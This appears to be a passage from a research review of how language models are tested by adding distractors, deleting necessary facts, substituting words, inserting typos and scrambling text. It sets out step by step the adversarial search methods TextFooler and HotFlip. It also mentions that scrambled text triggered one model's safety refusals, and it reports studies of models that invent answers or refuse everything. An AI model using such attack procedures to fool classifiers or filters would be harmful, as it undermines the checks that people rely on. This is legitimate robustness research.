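Similarity helps to explain the difference. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, put several problems into one prompt and asked five small open models to answer only one of them. They separately varied the number of extra problems and their similarity to the target. Similar problems reduced accuracy in arithmetic, where they shared the target's topic but needed a different operation, and reduced it more in analogies, where they suggested a competing rule. Similar problems didn't reduce accuracy when the model had to follow a chain of facts,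 because the names in the question identified the right chain.

Distractors also lowered accuracy much more when they were scattered among the relevant sentences than when they were kept separate. The models got 89.5% of the arithmetic problems right when the sentences were in order, 76.3% when the sentences within each problem were shuffled, and 55.1% when the sentences of different problems were mixed together.

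Adding text in the middle of a paragraph can also make a test less valid. Jia and Liang avoided the middle because a new sentence there can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. They thought the start was unsuitable too, since readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, so they added text at the end.

### Types of distractor in arithmetic

*†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added three types of distractor to arithmetic problems in Bangla. The table shows how each type would look in English, for the problem "Rina had 18 mangoes and sold 10. How many are left?"

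| Type | Example | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Related entity | Her brother had 12 mangoes. | The number belongs to someone else |
| Orthogonal attribute | Each mango weighed 200 grams. | The number measures something else |
| Null-effect event | She planned to sell 3 more but kept them. | The event did not happen |

The answer remains 8 in every case. To make sure the answers to the real problems also stayed the same, Al Nazi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each altered problem and then had a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training review it. They kept 3,685 altered problems.

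Adding related entities produced the highest error rates, between 46% and 94% across groups of models. The rates were 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% for null-effect events. These figures include problems that a model would have got wrong even without the added text.

Al Nazi and colleagues also measured the tradeoffs of resisting distractors. The next table gives results for the larger of their two problem sets. They gave Gemma 3 12B five examples, and it wrote out short solutions. Qwen3 8B is a reasoning model.

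| Model | Original accuracy | With distractors | Tokens written, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 612 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 66.9% | 3,534 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained with DAGGER | 78.8% | 66.8% | 356 |

DAGGER trains a model to list the quantities in a problem, mark each one as relevant or irrelevant, and link the relevant ones by arithmetic operations. A separate program then calculates the answer. The trained model lost 12 points on the altered problems, but it did as well on them as Qwen3 8B with a tenth of the tokens, even though its training included no deliberately inserted distractors.

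### Whether longer reasoning helps

Qwen3 8B lost 14.2 points on these problems and the untrained Gemma 3 12B lost 23.6. This gap is only weak evidence that reasoning protects against distractors, because the two models differ in many other ways and Qwen2.5 7B, which is not a reasoning model, lost 18.1.

For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Of the 38 models tested on both versions, 37 did worse with the passage, and accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. The table groups the models by whether they reason before answering.

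| Models | Without the passage | With it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the differences in points lost are too small to distinguish from chance. But this conclusion depends partly on the measure, since the reasoning models lost about half as much as those with no reasoning mode when the loss is calculated as a share of the answers they had got right.

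Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the loss in accuracy caused by adding the passage. The explanations did not reveal the errors either, since the final answer followed from the stated reasoning about as often with the passage (84.6% of responses) as without it (85.9%). Across repeated runs, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while the answers of reasoning models varied more.

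*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* also reports mixed results from adding irrelevant rules to logic problems. Two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, stayed at 100% accuracy with 128 irrelevant rules, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules.

Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. On NoisyBench, accuracy fell as models wrote more reasoning tokens with distractors present. Lee and colleagues also found that added text that was more similar to the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. But a more confusing item could cause both, so these results don't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

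Any such effect seems to require distractors that resemble the problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) added remarks about cognitive biases and other unrelated subjects to simple fruit-counting questions, and accuracy stayed close to perfect however long the models reasoned.

Added text can also change how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models wrote far fewer reasoning tokens when a problem followed long irrelevant text or unrelated earlier tasks. The distractors in the Bangla problems had the opposite effect, raising Qwen3 8B's output from 1,802 tokens to 3,534. A likely reason is that these distractors contained numbers the model had to consider and rule out, whereas the unrelated text contained nothing to work through.

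None of these tests covers the leading models released in autumn 2026. Akimitsu's paper dates from August, and the tests published in November used older open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3.

How a model reasons may matter more than how long it takes. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model by rewarding correct answers, which raised its ordinary average with lookalikes from 34.4 to 40.8. When they also rewarded it for picking out the useful information in the prompt, the average reached 42.9.

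## Deleting text

Testers delete redundant text to check that the model gives the same answer, necessary text to check that it abstains or asks for the missing fact, and nearly all the text to check whether it still answers with no basis. The table gives an example of each for the passage "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays" and the question "When does the clinic open on Tuesday?"

| What the tester deletes | What remains | What the model should do |
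|---|---|---|
| Something redundant | The clinic opens at 9 weekdays. (question unchanged) | Answer 9 |
| Something necessary | The clinic opens on weekdays. (question unchanged) | Say that the time is missing, or ask for it |
| Nearly everything | The question "does" (passage unchanged) | Ask what the question is |

In each case the tester has to know what information the deleted text contained. This is easy with a seven-word passage but harder with a longer text, where another sentence may repeat the deleted fact or a careful reader may be able to work it out. The model may also know the fact from its training.

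### Deleting nearly everything

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a procedure called input reduction, which shortens an input for as long as the model keeps its answer:

1. Record the model's answer *y* to the full input *x*, and the probability *f*(*y* | *x*) that the model gives it.
2. Calculate the importance of each word, which is how far that probability falls without it:

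$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

3. Delete the least important word.
4. Repeat with the shortened input, and stop before the model changes its answer.

Here *x*₋ᵢ is the input without its *i*-th word. To save time, Feng and colleagues used derivatives to estimate the importance of all the words at once. They also followed up to five deletion orders in parallel to find the shortest input that kept the model's answer the same.

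They shortened SQuAD questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, questions about pictures, and hypotheses from SNLI. In SNLI, the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They left the paragraphs, pictures and premises intact.

The model correctly answered the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the procedure cut SQuAD questions to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5.

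Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave different places for the Broncos and the Panthers. The first word deleted was "Broncos". The question then no longer identified a team, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence.

People could not do this. Their F1 score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones. When the hypothesis followed from the premise, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%, below the 33% that guessing would give.

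These models could not abstain, because SNLI offers only three labels and this version of SQuAD always has an answer in the paragraph. The problem is that their confidence did not drop as it should have. Feng and colleagues partly fixed this by training the SQuAD model to be unsure about reduced questions. After that, the procedure could cut questions only to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

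Researchers in the same period also used hypothesis-only tests, which delete the premise from each SNLI item and keep the hypothesis, and they usually trained a new model on the hypotheses alone. Whether a sentence follows from a premise depends on the premise, so a model that beats guessing without it must be using cues in how people wrote the hypotheses. As with the options-only tests described at the start, a high score doesn't show that a model uses these cues when it sees the whole item.

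### Predicting the damage

For smaller deletions, the tester needs a way to tell necessary text from redundant text. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, propose the Question Damage Score, which they calculate before giving the altered item to any model. They apply it to puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. The examples contain everything a solver needs.

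The calculation starts from a coverage matrix *F*, in which *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if example *j* contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't. A word whose row adds up to 1 occurs in only one example. Let *W*ᵣ be the set of words from the examples that also appear in question *r* or its gold answer. The score of example *j* is the number of questions that use a word found in no other example:

$$D_Q(j)=\Big|\big\{r:\ \text{some } i\in W_r \text{ has } F_{ij}=1 \text{ and } \textstyle\sum_{\ell}F_{i\ell}=1\big\}\Big|$$

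Take a puzzle in an invented language with three examples:

1. *nolu bake*, "the child's house"
2. *bake simo*, "the house's door"
3. *nolu timi*, "the child's boat"

Counting only the invented words, the matrix is:

| Word | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nolu | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| bake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| simo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| timi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The solver has to translate "the boat's door" (*timi simo*), "the child's door" (*nolu simo*) and "the house's child" (*bake nolu*). Two answers use *simo*, which occurs only in example 2, so example 2 scores 2. One answer uses *timi*, which occurs only in example 3, so example 3 scores 1. Example 1 contains no unique word, so it scores 0.

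However, deleting example 1 makes all three questions ambiguous. The two remaining examples have no word in common, so the solver can't tell whether the owner comes first or last, and *bake* could mean "house" or "door". Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that the score ignores word order and the way examples combine. They call it a conservative lower bound, but it can also overestimate the damage, because a word that occurs only once may consist of parts that occur elsewhere.

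### Damaged puzzles and legitimate inference

Of the 53 puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova used, 46 had at least one example with a score above zero. The puzzles contained 16 examples on average. For each puzzle, the researchers made one version without a randomly chosen example and another without the highest-scoring example. They told three models to rely only on the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer from it.

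Abstentions count as wrong answers in the table's scores. The last column leaves out puzzles on which the model abstained before the deletion.

| Model | Score on originals | Score after targeted deletion | Abstentions on 106 altered puzzles | New abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 30 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 6 | 2 |

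Majmudar and Filatova conclude that the models rarely abstain, which is true of GPT-5.4 and Gemini but hardly of Claude. Claude's new abstentions do not track the damage, though, since 10 came after random deletions and 11 after targeted ones. The study also counts abstentions by puzzle rather than by question. Most questions in a damaged puzzle can still be answered, so the counts don't show how often a model abstained on exactly the unanswerable ones.

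A model that answers a damaged question may have recovered the missing word by legitimate inference. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the targeted deletion removes the only example with *hoti*, "is". Two questions use that word, but one of them asks for a translation from Pali and so still contains *hoti*. The solver can work out the other words in that sentence, guess that the leftover one means "is", and use *hoti* to answer the other question.

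The same deletion removes *samano*, "philosopher", which is needed for a third answer. Under the formula, this question should also count as damaged, but Majmudar and Filatova list only two. A solver can form the word by taking *samane*, "philosophers", which remains in another example, and copying the endings of other nouns. Gemini answered seven of the puzzle's eight questions correctly (0.88) both before and after the deletion.

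Another possible explanation is that the models already know some of the languages. The set includes Turkish, Welsh and Swedish, and Gemini translated every Welsh and Swedish question correctly before and after the targeted deletion. When Majmudar and Filatova removed all the examples from all the puzzles, the models still scored between 15% and 27%. The instructions allow models to infer answers from the remaining examples but not to recall Welsh, and a correct answer could come from either.

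As a check, the researchers showed each model the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether the damaged version still supported those answers. Of the 46 puzzles with a supposedly indispensable example, GPT-5.4 judged 23 unsolvable, Claude 28 and Gemini 33. The models may have missed some damage, but there was good reason to disagree with the score for the Pali puzzle.

On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high after a deletion that it had judged would make the puzzle unsolvable as it did before, and on seven of them it scored higher. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these increases may be due to chance. The 21 also include a puzzle on which Gemini scored zero both times.

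Deleting apparently redundant text sometimes lowered the score. Gemini's score on a puzzle about Ulwa fell from 100% to 60% after the removal of an example that it had labelled dispensable. That label may have been wrong. In 13 of the 19 puzzles that Gemini labelled solvable after the targeted deletion, the deletion had removed a word that at least one question used.

### Deletions that certainly matter

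A tester can avoid these doubts by writing problems whose structure is known from the start. *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) generates arithmetic problems from a tree. One item has a stated price, and a single equation links each further item to an earlier one. In one problem, a burger costs 14 dollars, three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three scrambled eggs. Two burgers cost 28 dollars, so three eggs cost 24 and the sandwich costs 11.

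The program makes the problem unsolvable by deleting one link between the stated price and the item whose price the solver must find. Without the sentence about eggs and burgers, the solver has one equation with two unknown prices. Nothing else in the problem links the sandwich to the stated price, so the solver cannot infer what the sandwich costs. The Question Damage Score does not guarantee that a problem is unsolvable, but it works on published puzzles, which people wrote to be interesting and which models may have seen in training.

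Ouyang told the models to say if a problem lacked a necessary condition. GPT-4o still invented an answer to 14% of the unsolvable problems with the shortest chains and 61% of those with the longest. With the longest chains, it solved 84% of the intact problems and wrongly called only 2% unsolvable, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain most of the failures. It failed most often when the missing link was near the middle of the chain.

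A reasoning model, o3-mini, solved every intact problem but invented answers to 42% of the shortest unsolvable ones. Both models are now old.

Even when an item is provably unsolvable, people may not notice. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave people a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, including school mathematics problems from which other researchers had removed one quantity. The 83 participants who passed an attention check recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both kinds.

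The reasoning models compared were all fairly small, and all abstained less reliably than the human participants. People and models also tended to fail differently. A person asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name the one in their own country, while models were more likely to estimate a missing number and calculate with it.

### Refusing, assuming or asking

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of unanswerable question, including those with false premises, outdated facts or no agreed answer. It combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems. This almost certainly removes necessary information, but a question with no context is also easier to recognise as incomplete than a problem with one missing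 number.

Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They also abstained less often on mathematics questions, even though the training had made their mathematics answers more accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct final answers teaches models to give a definite answer to everything. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Newer models have long since replaced those tested, such as GPT-4o and o1.

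Abstention isn't always the most useful response. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, introduced the Missing-Premise Benchmark, a set of 274 problems that people had checked. One original problem describes a contest of ten questions in which a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered version leaves out the 5 and the 2. The benchmark scores replies as follows:

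| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Invents point values without saying so and gives a number | 0 |
| States an assumption about the points and gives a number | 25 |
| Says that the problem can't be solved | 50 |
| Gives a formula in terms of the unknown values | 75 |
| Asks for the point values | 100 |

If a correct answer earned *p* points and a wrong one lost *q*, the formula would be (29 + 10*q*)/(*p* + *q*). The ranking reflects a preference, and some users would rather have a clearly stated assumption than a refusal.

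Tong and colleagues count six kinds of alteration, but their list of examples has seven. Several are not deletions as this report defines them. One replaces a precise family relationship with a vague one, which is a modification. Another adds the words "less than 10" to a rule for "any positive integer *n*", and the question that follows is about 11. Most readers would probably extend the rule to 11, but a model that does so without comment scores 0.

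GPT-5 scored highest among the models that Tong and colleagues compared, with 20.1 out of 100, while the others scored between 4 and 12. GPT-5 was also the judge, and people agreed with about 98% of its verdicts on a sample of its own replies.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and carried on. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separated the two by having another model read the written reasoning and check whether it mentioned the missing information. They then calculated how often a model abstained once it had detected the gap:

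$$\text{abstention at detection}=\frac{\text{items where the model detects the gap and abstains}}{\text{items where the model detects the gap}}$$

A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 detected the gap in 45.3% of the items but abstained on only 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both therefore abstained in about 40% of the cases where they detected the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

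Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. They suggest that the rest may be redundant, for example because a model repeats its attempts at a solution.

Gu and colleagues trained both models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Abstention rose to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and 72.4% for Qwen3. Both models abstained on almost all of the items in which they detected a gap, so when Qwen3 still failed to abstain, its output usually didn't mention the gap.

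### Missing facts and supplied facts

Deletion tests whether a model notices a missing fact. In practice, users and search results often fill the gap with an unsupported fact. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether models that notice missing facts also question unsupported ones.

Each item was a school mathematics problem followed by a question that the problem didn't answer. Madiraju attached one of two kinds of invented premise to the question. A usable premise gave a number, as in "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", before a question about the total in dollars. An inert premise gave nothing to calculate with, as in "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". The premise was about a person in the problem in half the items and about someone new in the other half. This made four groups of 150 items.

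After the inert premise, one model replied that the total could not be determined because the problem gave no financial information. After the usable premise, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The table shows how often each model called the question unanswerable when the premise was about a person in the problem.

| Model | Inert premise | Usable premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% |
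| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% |

For both kinds of person, the usable premise lowered the rate by 8 to 30 points. A high score on deleted facts is therefore weak evidence that a model will question a fact it is given.

It is less clear whether the models made a mistake. As Madiraju points out, nobody told them to reject premises in the question, and "given that" invites the reader to accept what follows. On that reading, $42 is the correct answer to a conditional question. To rule this out, a tester would have to tell the model to use only facts from the original problem. The main experiment did not include this instruction.

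Another experiment is less open to this objection. Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B partly worked solutions and either deleted an intermediate result or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the correct final answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but 34.5% of the time after a replacement. The model could have checked the wrong number against the problem. However, the experiment tested only one small model.

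When Madiraju stated a missing fact as a premise instead of asking about it, Gemma-4-E2B's rate of objecting on Wikipedia passages fell from 94.7% to 52.7%. The effect did not appear in the two Qwen models, which objected at least 94% of the time in both conditions. Their results count against the prediction that the rate would fall. Madiraju calls them uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum, but that could only have hidden a rise.

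### Why answerable controls are necessary

If every item in a suite lacks a necessary fact, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. On the Missing-Premise Benchmark, such a model would score 50, more than twice GPT-5's score. Tong and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to ask, give a formula or abstain, and these scored 51.7 and 57.2. The benchmark alone can't show that the trained models are better than one that always refuses, so they were also tested on ordinary problems. The smaller model solved 91.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93.9% after training on answerable problems only.

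In practice, training can produce a model that always refuses. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a program to cross a maze, giving it full reward for reaching the goal and a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square. Under two standard training methods, the program soon retreated every time. One of these methods also produced a language model that abstained on every mathematics problem.

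The simplest control is the original item. If a pair counts as passed only when the model answers the original correctly and abstains on the damaged version, a model that always refuses scores 0, and so does one that always answers. The originals also show how often a more cautious model declines answerable questions. The DeepSeek model and Qwen3 declined none before the training by Gu and colleagues, but afterwards DeepSeek declined 7.6% and Qwen3 declined 5.3%.

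A prompt can do more harm. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to first label each question as one to answer, query or reject, and then reply. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of questions with contradictory premises that it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

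## Modifying text

When a tester replaces or reorders part of an item, the gold answer depends on how each new part relates to the old one. The table shows common changes to the problem "Dr Shah saw 12 patients on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many patients did she see in total?"

| Change | New wording | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 12 patinets | 36 |
| Lookalike character | Dr Shah, with a Cyrillic "a" | 36 |
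| Word with the same meaning | treated 12 patients | 36 |
| Different name | Dr Novak | 36 |
| Number format | twelve patients | 36 |
| Word order | On Monday, Dr Shah saw 12 patients | 36 |
| New value | 15 patients | 45 |
| Word with the opposite meaning | half as many on Tuesday | 18 |

The changes that keep the answer at 36 also keep the calculation the same, so they test whether the model can recognise the problem in a different form. The new value and the opposite word change the answer, so they test whether the model recalculates it.

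A model that saw a published problem in training may pass a reading test by recalling the answer, even if a few words are misspelt. Recomputation tests guard against this by changing the problem so that the model has to work out a new answer. But a model that fails one may have misread the problem, planned the wrong steps or made an arithmetic mistake.

An edit meant to test reading can accidentally test recomputation instead. For example, swapping the digits in "12" to make "21" changes the correct total to 63.

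### Searching for a damaging substitution

The standard way to find damaging word substitutions for text classifiers is a search guided by the classifier's confidence. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known version, TextFooler, the synonym program mentioned earlier. TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence scores but no access to its internals.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop.
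2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping common words such as "the", and list up to 50 words with similar embeddings.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by sentence embeddings.
4. Try each remaining candidate on the classifier. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stop.
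5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

Input reduction, described earlier, ranks words in a similar way but removes the least important ones.

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the word's score. With two labels, this doubles the score.

In this example with invented scores, a classifier correctly labels the review "A slow start, but a charming film." as positive, with a confidence of 0.80.

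| Word deleted | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.45 | 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 |
| start | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.92 | −0.12 |

The program starts with "charming" and then moves on to "start".

| Replacement | Check | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| charming → charm | Rejected as a noun | Not tried |
| charming → sickly | Rejected for changing the meaning | Not tried |
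| charming → delightful | Passed | 0.84 |
| charming → quaint | Passed | 0.58 (kept) |
| start → beginning | Passed | 0.57 |
| start → outset | Passed, sentence similarity 0.93 | 0.44 |
| start → opening | Passed, sentence similarity 0.96 | 0.47 (kept) |

The result is "A slow opening, but a quaint film", which the classifier labels negative. "Outset" would have lowered the confidence further, but "opening" also changes the label and stays closer to the original meaning.

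"Quaint" is fainter praise than "charming", but most readers would probably still call the review positive. The program can't check whether they would, which is why the meaning constraints discussed earlier matter so much.

The search used 13 queries: one for the original review, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates that passed. Real searches try many more candidates. The next table shows Jin and colleagues' results against BERT.

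| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Full film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

These post-attack accuracies are for attacks under the original, loose constraints. Under the stricter constraints described earlier, most attacks on film-review sentences failed.

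TextFooler can also miss substitutions that would fool the classifier. It ranks the words only once, although replacing one word may change the importance of the others, and it never returns to a word it has already replaced. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

TextAttack includes 24 published attacks and separates the search method from the text changes it tries. A tester can therefore keep the same search but use keyboard typos, lookalike characters or different grammatical forms of a word instead of synonyms.

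### Using gradients

A tester who has access to a classifier's internals can avoid trying every replacement. *HotFlip* represents the character at each position as a list with one entry per character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing *a* with *b* at position *i* changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated effect on the classifier's error *J* is

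$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where each derivative shows how quickly the error grows as that entry increases. Running the classifier once forwards and once backwards gives all the derivatives. With a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the tester can then compare 13,800 possible replacements without trying each one. The result is only an estimate, because derivatives describe very small changes and replacing a character is a large one.

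In one news item about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence in the wrong label. On average, the method changed about 4% of the characters in a text. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original texts to 85.7% on the altered ones.

Words were much harder to replace without changing the meaning. When *HotFlip* allowed at most two replacements, each a close synonym of the same part of speech, it found successful edits for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

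### People against programs

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares people with four programs at making a RoBERTa classifier mislabel film reviews. Forty-three participants replaced single words and saw the classifier's response after each attempt. They were told to preserve the meaning and the grammar. The programs attacked the same 170 reviews.

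The table's third column gives the share of successful edits after which other people still judged the review to have its original sentiment. The last column gives the average number of queries for the edits that passed this check.

| Attacker | Reviews mislabelled | Sentiment preserved | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
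| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are far more efficient. But the participants saw each word highlighted according to its importance, and the count leaves out the queries needed to calculate that importance, about one per word. Full reviews from this collection average 215 words in Jin and colleagues' sample, so the true total for people may be over 200, not far below BAE's 293. People still needed far fewer queries than the genetic search or SememePSO.

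People were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes for four reviews. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that they produced a successful, sentiment-preserving edit for about 28% of the reviews, compared with about 92% for TextFooler.

As in the earlier studies, some replacements that preserved a review's sentiment were poor synonyms. In one negative review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in the phrase "one of the dullest movies", yet people still rated the review as very negative. The same replacement would have made a one-sentence review invalid as a test item.

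### Typos and current models

Searches like TextFooler's were designed for classifiers that choose from a few labels. Testers of current language models more often make random changes at a fixed rate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in questions from four datasets. The datasets cover yes-or-no questions about a passage, physical common sense, plausible continuations of a text, and school mathematics (the widely used GSM8K).

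The experiment tested two kinds of typo. A keyboard slip replaces a character with the one on a neighbouring key, as in "expkains", and a typo swap exchanges two adjacent characters, as in "porblem". The table gives accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Reasoning | Original | Keyboard slips | Typo swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 42% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 90% | 86% | 70% |
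| GPT-5.4 | Off | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 96% | 87% | 73% |

Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on the original problems but didn't protect it from typo swaps, which cost it 20 points.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4's reasoning mode makes it more fragile. Averaged over the four datasets, keyboard slips lowered the model's accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. This is suggestive, but each dataset had only 100 items per model, so the results on any one dataset are uncertain. For example, GPT-4o's direct answers were 8 points more accurate with keyboard slips than without, which is probably due to chance.

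A more serious problem with the drop on GSM8K is that typo swaps could also affect numbers, while the gold answer stayed the same. If "48" becomes "84", a model that correctly calculates with 84 gets no credit. In an analysis of four smaller models, typo swaps turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by saying that numbers are evidence and the model can't recover them from the surrounding text. They acknowledge that an altered number still looks valid and that no spell-checker could detect the change. But a person couldn't detect it either, so many of these items are invalid and the model's answer may be right.

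The 33% suggests that the smaller models also have a real weakness with misspelt words. The study gives no such breakdown for GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how much of its loss is real.

Results for Llama-3.3-70B fit the suspicion about numbers. Typo swaps lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 95% to 79% but barely changed its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, which went from 88% to 89%. The typos split words into unusual tokens in both datasets.

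Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to this splitting, which they found also draws the models' attention to the broken words. Adding fillers such as "um" made the text longer without splitting words and had almost no effect. But errors typical of scanning software split words even more than typo swaps did, and Llama still scored 91% to 93% on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues suggest that those fragments are more familiar to the model. Alternatively, numbers may be easier to recover after such errors.

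A tester can settle this by applying the typos only to words that contain no digits. Any remaining drop would be due to misreading.

### Is scrambled text still a minor edit?

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Each method follows a fixed rule that a program can reverse exactly. One reverses the letters of every word, another reverses the order of the words, and a third writes the text into a grid that must be read up and down the columns. Some also add text, for instance by mixing in the words of a second problem.

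For every method except one, the prompt explained the rule and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it. The exception put "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and Golikov and colleagues thought this method needed no explanation.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy over all 13 methods for some of the eight models.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
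| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's loss was mostly due to refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. The figure is therefore a poor measure of Claude's ability to solve the problems.

Golikov and colleagues say their changes preserve both the meaning and the difficulty of the problem. The gold answer certainly stays the same. An exact rule is a stronger guarantee than a supposed synonym, because reversing the rule restores the original text.

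But by other standards these are large edits. Reversing the letters of each word turns the earlier clinic passage into "ehT cinilc snepo ta 9 no syadkeew", which changes six of its seven words. A reader may barely notice one misspelt word but has to decode this sentence deliberately. Golikov and colleagues assume a reader with pen and paper.

A model can fail a scrambled item at either the decoding or the mathematics. On the AIME 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from decoding or its side effects.

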